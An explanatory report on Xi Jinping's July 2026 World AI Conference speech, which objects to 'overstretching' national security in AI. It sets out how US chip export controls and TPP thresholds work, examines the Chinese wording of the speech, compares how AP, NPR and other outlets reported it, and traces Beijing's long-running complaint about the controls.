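# Xi Jinping's 2026 charge that US export controls on AI overstretch national security

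## The Shanghai conference and the US chip controls

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, the president of China, told an AI conference in Shanghai that no single country should dominate artificial intelligence, and called on governments to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI. Since 2022 the United States has cited national security as its reason for keeping its most powerful AI chips out of China. News agencies took those restrictions to be Xi's target, although he did not name the country or the chips.

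The restrictions are export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In his speech, Xi was repeating a longstanding Chinese complaint about them, as Ng and Chan noted in their Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026).

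### The conference and the new organisation

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held since 2018, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July and was the first that Xi attended in person. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, described his speech there as a signal that Beijing intends to lead global AI governance. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2026), in *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, reported that 102 countries and international organisations took part, along with 1,568 experts, 432 of them foreign guest speakers. A year earlier, delegates came from just over 40 countries and organisations.

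*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 companies showed some 3,000 products at the exhibition. Huawei, a Chinese technology group that cannot freely buy the best American chips, displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing system that links thousands of the company's own AI chips. During the exhibition, the Beijing start-up Moonshot, which faces the same restriction, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

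President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), describes them as echoing Xi's proposals. The account is the host's paraphrase, and it mentions their general support for sharing AI among all countries but no remarks about export controls, so it is weak evidence that any of them shares the Chinese view of the American rules.

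On 16 July, the day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it at the July 2025 conference, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its aim as promoting international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. Vaid added Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counted 12 Asian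 and 10 African countries in all.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on AI supply chains that began in late 2025 and includes Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. None of those six is among the WAICO founders named above, so the comparison has some merit as a description of how countries are aligned. But Pax Silica covers the supply of materials and machinery for AI, whereas WAICO's published aims concern cooperation and governance and do not address the chip trade.

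### How a US export control works

American controls on chips combine a list of products with a list of customers, and both reach well beyond American territory.

The product list, called the Commerce Control List, gives each entry a code and a technical description. Since October 2022, the most advanced chips for training and running large AI models have had the code 3A090, and computers containing them have had the code 4A090. The code and the destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence from BIS, which reviews applications under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants can expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its merits. A change in review policy can therefore change a chip's availability in China even if its code stays the same.

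The Entity List names companies and individuals who may not receive specified items without a licence. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a law-review article on the controls, Steinfeld traces how the list's use against Chinese firms changed. In 2016 the Obama administration listed the telecoms company ZTE for re-exporting goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions. In May 2019 the first Trump administration added Huawei, officially on similar grounds. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, out of concern over military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. The US government was now treating a Chinese company's ability to make advanced chips as the threat. Much of what Beijing calls overstretching began with this shift from punishing sanctions breaches to trying to prevent a capability.

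The controls can also apply to chips that never enter the United States, such as those a factory in Taiwan makes for a customer in China. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers a good from a foreign factory if the producer used certain US technology, software or equipment to make it. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so few fall outside the rule. It bars TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them written after 2018.

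BIS has unusual freedom in setting and applying the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change the rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, and the bureau hears appeals against its own licence refusals. Steinfeld adds that US courts tend to defer to agencies on national security. In practice, the same officials decide what the security need is, where to draw the technical line and who gets an exemption.

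The controls still fall some way short of an embargo on chips. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in September 2025, China still has access to older generations of chip technology, some advanced chips under licence, open-source technology, materials, training for Chinese staff, and computing on other companies' machines.

### The performance line

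To decide which chips are "advanced", BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the arithmetic of a neural network consists mostly of these steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, and if it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

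The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, since 300 × 16 = 4,800, or with 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The rule gives both examples.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. (Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for matrices full of zeros, which the chip can skip, but the rule doesn't count that speedup.) Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide from the data-centre company Introl, gives the same TPP for the H200, a later chip with the same processing speed and faster memory.

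Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the control thresholds. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 2023 rule's second tier, below the main threshold, begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate "performance density", so the H20 falls 32 points short. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and limiting it prevents buyers from getting round the rule by combining many small chips to match a forbidden one. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled if its density reaches 3.2, but the H20, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 2.9. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's, consistent with McGuire's figure of more than six times the processing power in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

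| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,300 | about 20,800 | 6.0 |

The last column shows memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. This is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. A chip can therefore fall well below the threshold for training models and still be very good at running them, which largely explains the H20's unusual history in 2025.

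### From October 2022 to July 2026

The present system dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. The rule created the control-list entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, set a presumption of denial for most sales to China, and tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them. The stated reasons were China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and its surveillance of its own citizens. BIS described the chip control as unilateral, meaning that no international export control regime had agreed to it.

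The 2022 version covered chips at about the level of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, it applied only to chips that met thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the interconnect of the H100, left most of the chip unchanged, and sold it in China as the H800. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

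The block came with the October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the interconnect test, introduced the density test, and extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China. A change that received less notice at the time required sellers to get a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to prevent Chinese firms from setting up data centres in third countries and training their models there. Nvidia responded to the new thresholds by introducing the H20.

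In December 2024 the Biden administration added more than 140 entries to the Entity List and created two foreign direct product rules. It also placed a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes this memory as critical for AI applications. Earlier controls covered processors and chip factories but not this memory.

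The widest measure came on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, when BIS published its framework for AI diffusion. The framework set out to regulate the spread of advanced AI chips worldwide. For the first time, it also controlled model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, for the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

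In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip's TPP had not changed and was still below the published threshold. In July the government let sales resume. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, criticised the decision and asked for new rules. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales in China.

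President Donald Trump took a larger step on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The fee soon led to a dispute over whether a security measure should include one at all. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, exports may not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must also screen its customers so that barred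 parties cannot use the chips remotely.

In 2022 BIS held that national security required it to refuse exports of chips at the level of the A100, which has a TPP of about 5,000. In 2026 it made it possible to export chips with more than three times that score, such as the H200, and called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controls should evolve with the technology, which is a fair point, since the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product. Still, BIS used national security to justify both the restriction and its loosening, which shows how broadly the term can be applied.

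The US tightened its controls shortly before Xi's speech. On 31 May 2026, BIS posted guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Asia Times reported that Chinese firms had been buying restricted Nvidia processors through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), this loophole emerged after the government shelved the diffusion framework. Quartz also cited a chip supply chain source who had told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through the loophole in about a year, though a single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large number.

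BIS maintained that it was only clarifying requirements in force since 2023. The text supports this, since the headquarters clause is in the October 2023 rule and the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for these buyers. Little changed legally on 31 May, though much may have changed commercially if sellers had come to assume the clause would not be enforced. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which responds to American controls and runs China's own, protested on 4 June. Its spokesperson He Yongqian said that the United States had "repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security" and harmed Chinese companies, as reported in Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). In that report, He Yongqian did not address what the 2023 rule had already required.

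### Relations between Washington and Beijing in July 2026

The protest came three weeks after a friendly summit in Beijing, where Xi received Trump with a welcome ceremony on 14 May. Both governments spoke afterwards of strategic stability, but Liu compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. The White House presented a package of deals, while Beijing set out a doctrine. After the visit the two sides also agreed to hold a dialogue on the development and governance of AI. When the Shanghai conference opened, they were preparing for what Vaid described as the first government-level AI talks of Trump's administration, so Xi had a practical reason not to name the United States.

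The night before, in a televised *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (2026), Trump accused China of the "largest compromise of election data in history" and of illicitly acquiring 220 million US voter files. The Miller Center, which publishes the transcript, notes that most state voter registration files are publicly available. Price, Tucker and Binkley (2026), in *Trump uses primetime address to the nation to once again raise doubts*, placed the speech in a long series of unproven claims about the 2020 election, which Trump lost. DW reported that China rejected the accusation.

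Trump spoke at the White House on Thursday evening, which was Friday morning in Shanghai, twelve hours ahead, and Xi gave his speech that same morning. The timing, which made for striking headlines, is a poor guide to what Xi meant, because Trump's address did not mention AI or chips and a keynote of this kind is hardly drafted in an hour or two. MOFCOM's protest of 4 June, six weeks earlier, matches Xi's sentence about national security much more closely.

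## What Xi said and how AP, NPR and The Next Web read it

Xi's speech runs to about 1,300 words in English, and foreign reports relied on two sentences from it. In one he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". In the other he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". News stories usually quoted the two close together, but in the speech they are several paragraphs apart and serve different purposes. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) prints the Chinese text beside the official English.

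### The sentence about national security

The central part of the speech has four "observations", which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) sorted the next day under development, security, civilization and governance. The sentence about national security ends the observation on security.

Xi began that passage by asking for AI that is "secure and controllable". He said governments should prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control" through measures including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Immediately afterwards, he urged against overstretching national security and "placing one country's security over that of others".

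The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the passage reads more smoothly in Chinese than in English, where it seems to jump from the safety of a technology to a quarrel between states. The word occurs five times in the passage, twice for the safety of AI and three times for the security of countries. The official translators used only "secure" and "security" here, but elsewhere in the speech they translated one *anquan* as "safety and security". The China newsletter Sinocism edited a second translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the AI model Claude drafted. Where Xi asks about algorithms that take part in decisions, this translation has "safety" and the official one has "security".

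The word *tongshi* (同时) joins the appeal to the rest of the passage. The official translation, "in the meantime", suggests that one thing happens while another is pending. "At the same time" is closer, and the same translators used it when the word appeared again later in the speech. On that reading, the sentence limits what precedes it: governments should take the dangers of AI seriously but not let that concern grow into a general claim of national security.

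*Fanhua* (泛化), the verb translated as "overstretching", combines a word for "broad" with an ending like the English "-ise". It literally means "to generalise", and Chinese engineers use it neutrally for an AI model's ability to handle cases it has not seen before. In politics, it is a criticism of applying a category to things that do not belong in it. Anyone who makes this criticism accepts that national security justifies some measures but not others. Xi did not say where the boundary lies or how to recognise a measure that crosses it.

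In the same sentence, Xi also criticized placing one's own security above that of others, a charge that drew less attention. This is separate from overstretching, which means treating too many things as security matters. A government could put its own security first while still defining security narrowly. Taken literally, the charge would apply to almost every government, since a state's security policy normally puts its own population first.

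For their Associated Press story, Ng and Chan used wording that differs from the official English and is in places nearer to the Chinese.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English | Ng and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 泛化国家安全概念 | generalise the concept of national security | "overstretching the national security concept" | "overstretching the concept of national security" |
| 把本国安全凌驾于他国安全之上 | set one's own country's security above other countries' security | "placing one country's security over that of others" | "placing one's own security above that of other countries" |
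| 的做法 | the practice of | left out | "the practice of" |
| 某个国家的独奏 | a solo by some one country | "a solo performance by a single country" | "a solo performance by any single country" |
| 全球合作的交响 | a symphony of global cooperation | "a symphony of international cooperation" | "a symphony of global cooperation" |

The word for "practice" matters a little because Xi used it to object to something countries already do, whereas readers could take the official English as a warning about the future.

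### The "solo performance" line

Xi used the musical image much later, after reviewing China's AI industry and its diplomatic initiatives. He introduced it with a saying that a single string cannot make music, then turned immediately to the founding of WAICO. He followed with pledges to developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In context, the line mainly promotes the new organisation.

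Xi's phrase *mouge guojia* (某个国家) may also hint at a particular country. It can mean "any one country" or "a certain country" that the speaker prefers not to name. The official translation, "a single country", keeps only the general sense. It is unclear from the Chinese which meaning Xi intended.

Ng and Chan paraphrased Xi as saying that AI "should not be dominated by any single nation", which is looser than the text. His objection to a solo does not exclude one country leading a large joint effort and holding the most power in it. That difference suits the Chinese government, which has just opened an AI organisation in its largest city. AFP's *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026) uses the same paraphrase in its headline, and South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) uses a stronger verb. Both make the remark sound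 more like a verdict on American power than it is.

### What Xi left out

Xi mentioned the United States once, as the home of the Dartmouth workshop in New Hampshire, where a group of young scholars proposed the concept of artificial intelligence seventy years ago. He did not mention chips, computing power, export controls or technological self-reliance, the Chinese policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products. *Xi Jinping calls for global AI cooperation*, a report in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, wrongly says he criticised export controls that "could hinder innovation". A writer could easily make this mistake by confusing the usual interpretation of the speech with the speech itself.

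Premier Li Qiang was blunter at the same conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned against "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" and called the short supply of computing power and chips a bottleneck, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Xi did not mention chips a year later, perhaps because of his rank or because AI talks with Washington were being prepared. Neither reason would mean that Beijing had dropped the grievance.

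Chinese officials and state media also separated the two sentences afterwards. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the security sentence in its summary of the speech and dropped the one about a solo performance. A week later, Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026), a commentary for foreign readers, kept the solo performance sentence, dropped the security one, and mentioned no American measure.

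On the day of the speech, the conference issued the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese news site Jiemian published. The statement repeats much of Xi's passage on safety, including early warning and human control, but omits his sentence about national security. Its closest reference to the chip dispute is a call to "preserve the stability of AI industrial and supply chains". A chair's statement is the host's summary and other governments do not have to sign it, so China could have included the complaint. By leaving it out, the hosts kept it a Chinese position and spared their guests from having to decide whether to endorse it.

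### One AP story under several headlines

Much of the English-speaking world learned of the speech from Ng and Chan. The American public broadcaster NPR ran their story, so it is not a separate source for the view that Xi was aiming at US restrictions, though it is sometimes cited as one. *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), the copy published by WYSU, an NPR member station in Ohio, has an NPR copyright line and is signed by the Associated Press. NPR's own version, preserved by Stealth Edit Watch (2026), a website that records changes to news pages, also credits AP. The copies at ABC News and PBS are not separate sources either.

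The headline shifted towards Xi's criticism of the United States as the story spread. ABC News ran an early copy as *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), a headline that does not mention the United States. By early afternoon in New York, the headline on the PBS copy of Ng and Chan included the words "chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing". Two days later, the New Zealand broadcaster TVNZ ran the text as Associated Press' *China's Xi chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing* (2026), leaving the call for global effort out of the headline.

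The headline changed less than a comparison of the first and last versions suggests. NPR's version, from 3:17 a.m., already had a second half, "as US curbs squeeze China's tech access". The page address of the ABC copy breaks off at "us", so ABC may have cut the same words. American curbs were probably in the AP headline from early on. The last headline made them the target of Xi's rebuke rather than the background to his remarks, although he had said nothing more in the meantime.

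The body of the story also changed, but both versions call the security sentence a repetition of "a longstanding Chinese complaint". Both also say that American-led restrictions have kept advanced technologies from China, "spurring China's efforts to build its own know-how". The reporters make this causal claim in their own voice. Neither version contains the word "chips", and the subject comes up only in another AP story, reached through a link.

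In the later version, Ng and Chan added comments by the consultant George Chen, who had attended the conference and said that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". They also added a subheading about China stepping up "self-reliance". Most of the material under it, such as Huawei's computing system and the five-year plan, was already in the morning story. The additions were the latest Chinese models and the American accusation that Chinese developers copy US models through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. AP therefore made the link between the speech and self-reliance. The link may be sound background, but it is not evidence of what Xi meant, and much of what he said was about openness and sharing.

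### The Next Web, SCMP and DW

The technology news site The Next Web went further than AP. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the solo performance line as aimed at developing countries "and, by implication, at Washington". Alongside the security sentence, it comments that the governance pitch "doubled as a critique of US policy". The summary at the top of the page says that Xi used the speech to "needle US export controls". Stanciuc marked the first reading as an inference. The summary states the last as fact, although the speech does not mention those controls.

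Of the news reports, the one in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, stays closest to the Chinese wording. Ma wrote that Xi was "taking aim at the growing securitisation of the technology". In the study of international relations, securitisation means turning an ordinary issue into a matter of security, and it is about the closest English equivalent of *fanhua*. Ma cited "export controls and corporate blacklists" as background, which covers the Entity List as well as the chip thresholds.

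Independently of AP, the South China Morning Post's live page on the speech links US restrictions to China's pursuit of self-reliance. It says Beijing has accelerated its drive for technological self-reliance "as" Washington maintains strict controls on advanced semiconductors and restricts overseas access to top AI models. The word "as" leaves open whether the controls caused the drive. The page also widens the complaint by including restrictions on models as well as chips.

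The German broadcaster DW published two accounts that suggest different readings. On the day of the speech, Vaid placed Xi's sentence about security shortly after a remark that the United States and the European Union have restricted technology *imports* from China on security grounds. Those measures concern what Chinese companies may sell abroad, while the chip controls concern what they may buy. Four days later, Zheng (2026) wrote in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Xi "did not openly reference the United States" but that Beijing's effort to challenge American dominance was "unmistakable". That judgement rests more on the whole conference, including its open-weight models and new organisation, than on one sentence.

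Other outlets put the security sentence in different contexts. *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI*, in Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News, follows it directly with the US limits on chip exports. AFP preceded it with worries about military AI and its use by hackers and terrorists. For Reuters, Chen, Hall and Baptista wrote that China is trying to avoid becoming "a rule-taker" in a sector increasingly shaped by US companies and export controls. MLex's *China's Xi pushes global AI governance, warns of national barriers* (2026), written for specialists in regulation, reported Xi's neglected second charge, that countries put their own security first at the expense of others.

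The reports agree on what Xi said but differ in the sentence each journalist placed next to his words, and readers learn what he was talking about mostly from that sentence. AP, Ma and Stanciuc concluded separately that the United States was the target, so their agreement is some evidence that it was. It is weaker evidence about chips, where their accounts diverge.

### What the China specialists noticed

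Stanford University's DigiChina project, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, asked five specialists about the conference for its *Forum*. None of their answers discusses the sentence about national security.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, was struck by the words "loss of control" near the end of the speech. She knew of no earlier time Xi had applied them specifically to AI. She doubted that he meant what Western AI safety researchers mean, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed to the prominence of "inherent and secondary" risks. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave such matters to the end of their speeches, and have more reason to address them now that Chinese models are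 approaching the frontier.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, heard in the speech a renewed commitment to open-source AI, while cost and risk are both pushing Chinese companies to close their models. She also expected tighter regulation at home. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, read the speech as an open attempt to win friends outside the West. She observed that policymakers in Washington, who tend to dismiss such lines, are not the intended audience. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America wrote mostly about the exhibition and the debates there on how to govern AI agents. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a separate Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), also treated the speech as a statement of an open AI strategy.

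The specialists' silence is consistent with the journalists' reports. People who follow Chinese policy have heard the complaint about national security many times and had little reason to comment on it again, which fits AP's description of it as longstanding. Their silence also reflects how little of the speech the complaint took up. It was one 26-word sentence in a speech mostly about development, safety and cooperation, and a reader who knew only the later AP headlines would expect a quite different speech.

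### Chip controls or something wider?

The main reason to read the sentence as a reference to chips is that Chinese ministries have used *fanhua* against American chip rules for years. MOFCOM had protested in similar terms only six weeks earlier. Xi also limited his remark to "the field of AI", where the chip controls are the oldest and most far-reaching measure that Washington defends on national security grounds, so an official in the hall who knew the phrase would have thought of them at once.

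Beijing's past use of the phrase cannot show that Xi meant only chips, however, because Beijing applies it to other measures as well. By the summer of 2026, he could have meant several measures affecting AI. Chinese companies were on the Entity List, and Australia and Taiwan had barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the foreign ministry answered American accusations about intellectual property and Chinese AI laboratories by demanding an end to "technological coercion".

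The most recent American case involved AI models rather than chips. In early June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the newest models of the American company Anthropic because of their hacking abilities, and it had lifted them by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. George Chen told KrASIA, a business news site, that uncertainty over these controls gave China an opening to present itself to emerging countries as the more stable partner. For a minister from one of those countries, suddenly losing access to an American model was a more immediate worry than the performance threshold for chips bound for China.

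Xi's audience is another reason to prefer the wider reading. Most of the governments he was courting have no say over whether Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies, but they do decide whether to allow Chinese models and data centres into their own ministries and networks. Washington will tell some of them that these are a security risk, and Xi's appeal to "jointly oppose" the overuse of national security gives them a reason to discount that advice. Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, described WAICO as a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology, and the appeal would help with that even if there were no chip controls.

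The two readings are compatible because the chip controls are one instance of the conduct Xi described. He almost certainly had American policy in mind, very likely including the chip controls, but reporting that he condemned those controls specifically goes too far. The general wording let him complain about Washington two months after a friendly summit without accusing it of anything. It also made no exception for China, at a time when Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July cited by FDD.

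## Beijing's case that national security is being overstretched

Chinese officials had been accusing the US of overstretching national security for seven years before Xi did so in Shanghai. They made the charge first about American measures against individual companies, then about the chip controls, and eventually about AI as a whole. They have seldom argued it at length, and their reasoning is spread across press briefings, speeches and policy documents. Taken together, it makes a stronger case than any single statement suggests.

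### From Huawei to AI

In mid-May 2019 the Trump administration issued an executive order barring American firms from using telecoms equipment from companies that posed a security risk, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Gao Feng, the spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce, responded to both measures on 16 May. He said of the equipment ban that nobody should use national security as "a tool for trade protectionism", and of the Entity List that China opposed "generalizing the concept of national security and abusing export control policies" (Ministry of Commerce, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce*, 2019). China's complaint therefore covered US imports as well as exports from early on, which supports the wider reading of Xi's sentence in 2026.

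A day later a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of making national security "a catch-all phrase", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lu Kang's Regular Press Conference on May 17, 2019* (2019). In an August 2020 dispute over the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, another spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said the United States had "stretched the concept of national security" without providing any evidence, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes US bullying of non-US enterprises* (2020).

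Xi was using the phrase by 17 January 2022, when he told an online meeting of the World Economic Forum that he objected to overstretching national security "to hold back economic and technological advances of other countries" (Xi, 2022, *President Xi Jinping's message to The Davos Agenda in full*). That was nine months before the American chip rules of October 2022, so the phrase did not begin as a reply to them. When the rules came, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called them self-isolating and accused Washington of abusing export controls to protect its "technological hegemony". The remarks reported by Jeong, in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*, do not include the overstretching phrase.

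By the end of 2023, Chinese officials regularly accused the United States of overstretching national security when they responded to questions about chips. That December, after US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had called for action to keep advanced chips from China, the commerce ministry's He Yadong said that the United States "has been overstretching the concept of national security" (Wang 2023, *China opposes US' limits to its semiconductors*). On 25 November 2024, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning made the same charge about curbs that Washington had not yet announced (Global Times 2024, *Chinese foreign ministry slams US' planned chip restrictions*). China Daily reported that both ministries repeated it in early December, after the United States had restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 136 Chinese entities to its Entity List.

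Xi took the complaint to other leaders. In November 2022 he asked the president of South Korea, a leading maker of memory chips, to oppose "overstretching the concept of security" in economic cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022). A year later he raised it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco. The English wording varies between reports, so a search for a single phrase will miss some of the history. Xinhua's *Xi reiterates opposition to politicizing economic, trade issues* (2023) uses "overstretching" for the San Francisco speech, while Asia News Network's *Xi* (2023) says he opposed attempts to "impose security implications" on trade.

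Xi made the most careful version of his charge to President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. He accepted that all countries need to safeguard their national security. But he said they should not overstretch the concept, "still less use it as a pretext" for containing others, according to Xinhua's *Xi tells Biden US shouldn't overstretch national security concept* (2024). These accusations differ because a government can overstretch national security sincerely, out of excessive caution, whereas a pretext implies bad faith. Chinese spokespeople usually don't distinguish between the two.

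In Shanghai, Xi left out the references to a pretext and to the aim of holding other countries back. This made the sentence more polite but vaguer, because a measure's aim was the closest his earlier versions came to a test of when a government has gone too far.

### How the argument works

Beijing argues that most of what Washington restricts is ordinary commercial technology. In August 2020 the foreign ministry's Zhao Lijian said that TikTok was a place to share joy and display talent and had "nothing to do with national security" (quoted in Global Times, *US ban on TikTok unreasonable suppression of non-US firms without evidence*, 2020). Xi (2026), in *Full text*, grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Armies used all three of these earlier technologies, but their largest effects were on civilian life, and a country that denied them to others would have held back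 whole economies.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' main statement of principles on AI, draws a similar line. It calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to AI in the military field, and for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI in general. This distinction is easier to apply to a video app than to a chip, because the same processors can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory, and the company that sold them would struggle to find out how they are used. The Chinese statements on chips quoted here do not address that difficulty.

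Beijing also argues that almost every important industry has some connection with a country's security, so a government could restrict whatever it likes if any connection were enough. Wang Wenbin made this point to Washington over TikTok, saying that by American logic other countries could "take similar measures against any American company" (ANI, 2020).

American officials can point to limits on the controls, such as published performance thresholds. But BIS sets those thresholds itself, and since 2022 it has both substantially tightened and substantially loosened the restrictions on sales to China. Beijing can make this argument without proving bad faith, because even an honest agency with so much discretion could broaden its idea of security a little every year.

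The second half of Xi's sentence, about placing one country's security over that of others, reflects the doctrine of indivisible security. The doctrine is part of the Global Security Initiative, a set of foreign policy principles that Xi proposed in 2022. A Chinese scholar summarised it in the same journal issue as Zhu (2024), *总体国家安全观的战略意涵再认识*, an essay on China's national security thinking. The scholar wrote that the security interests of all countries are equal and depend on one another, so a government seeking its own security should take account of other countries' reasonable concerns and should not gain security at their expense.

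The doctrine includes a prediction as well as a moral rule. In June 2022, Xi told the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that some countries were seeking "absolute security" through military alliances and pursuing dominance at others' expense. He said the world would become more turbulent and less secure if this continued (Beijing Municipal Government, 2022).

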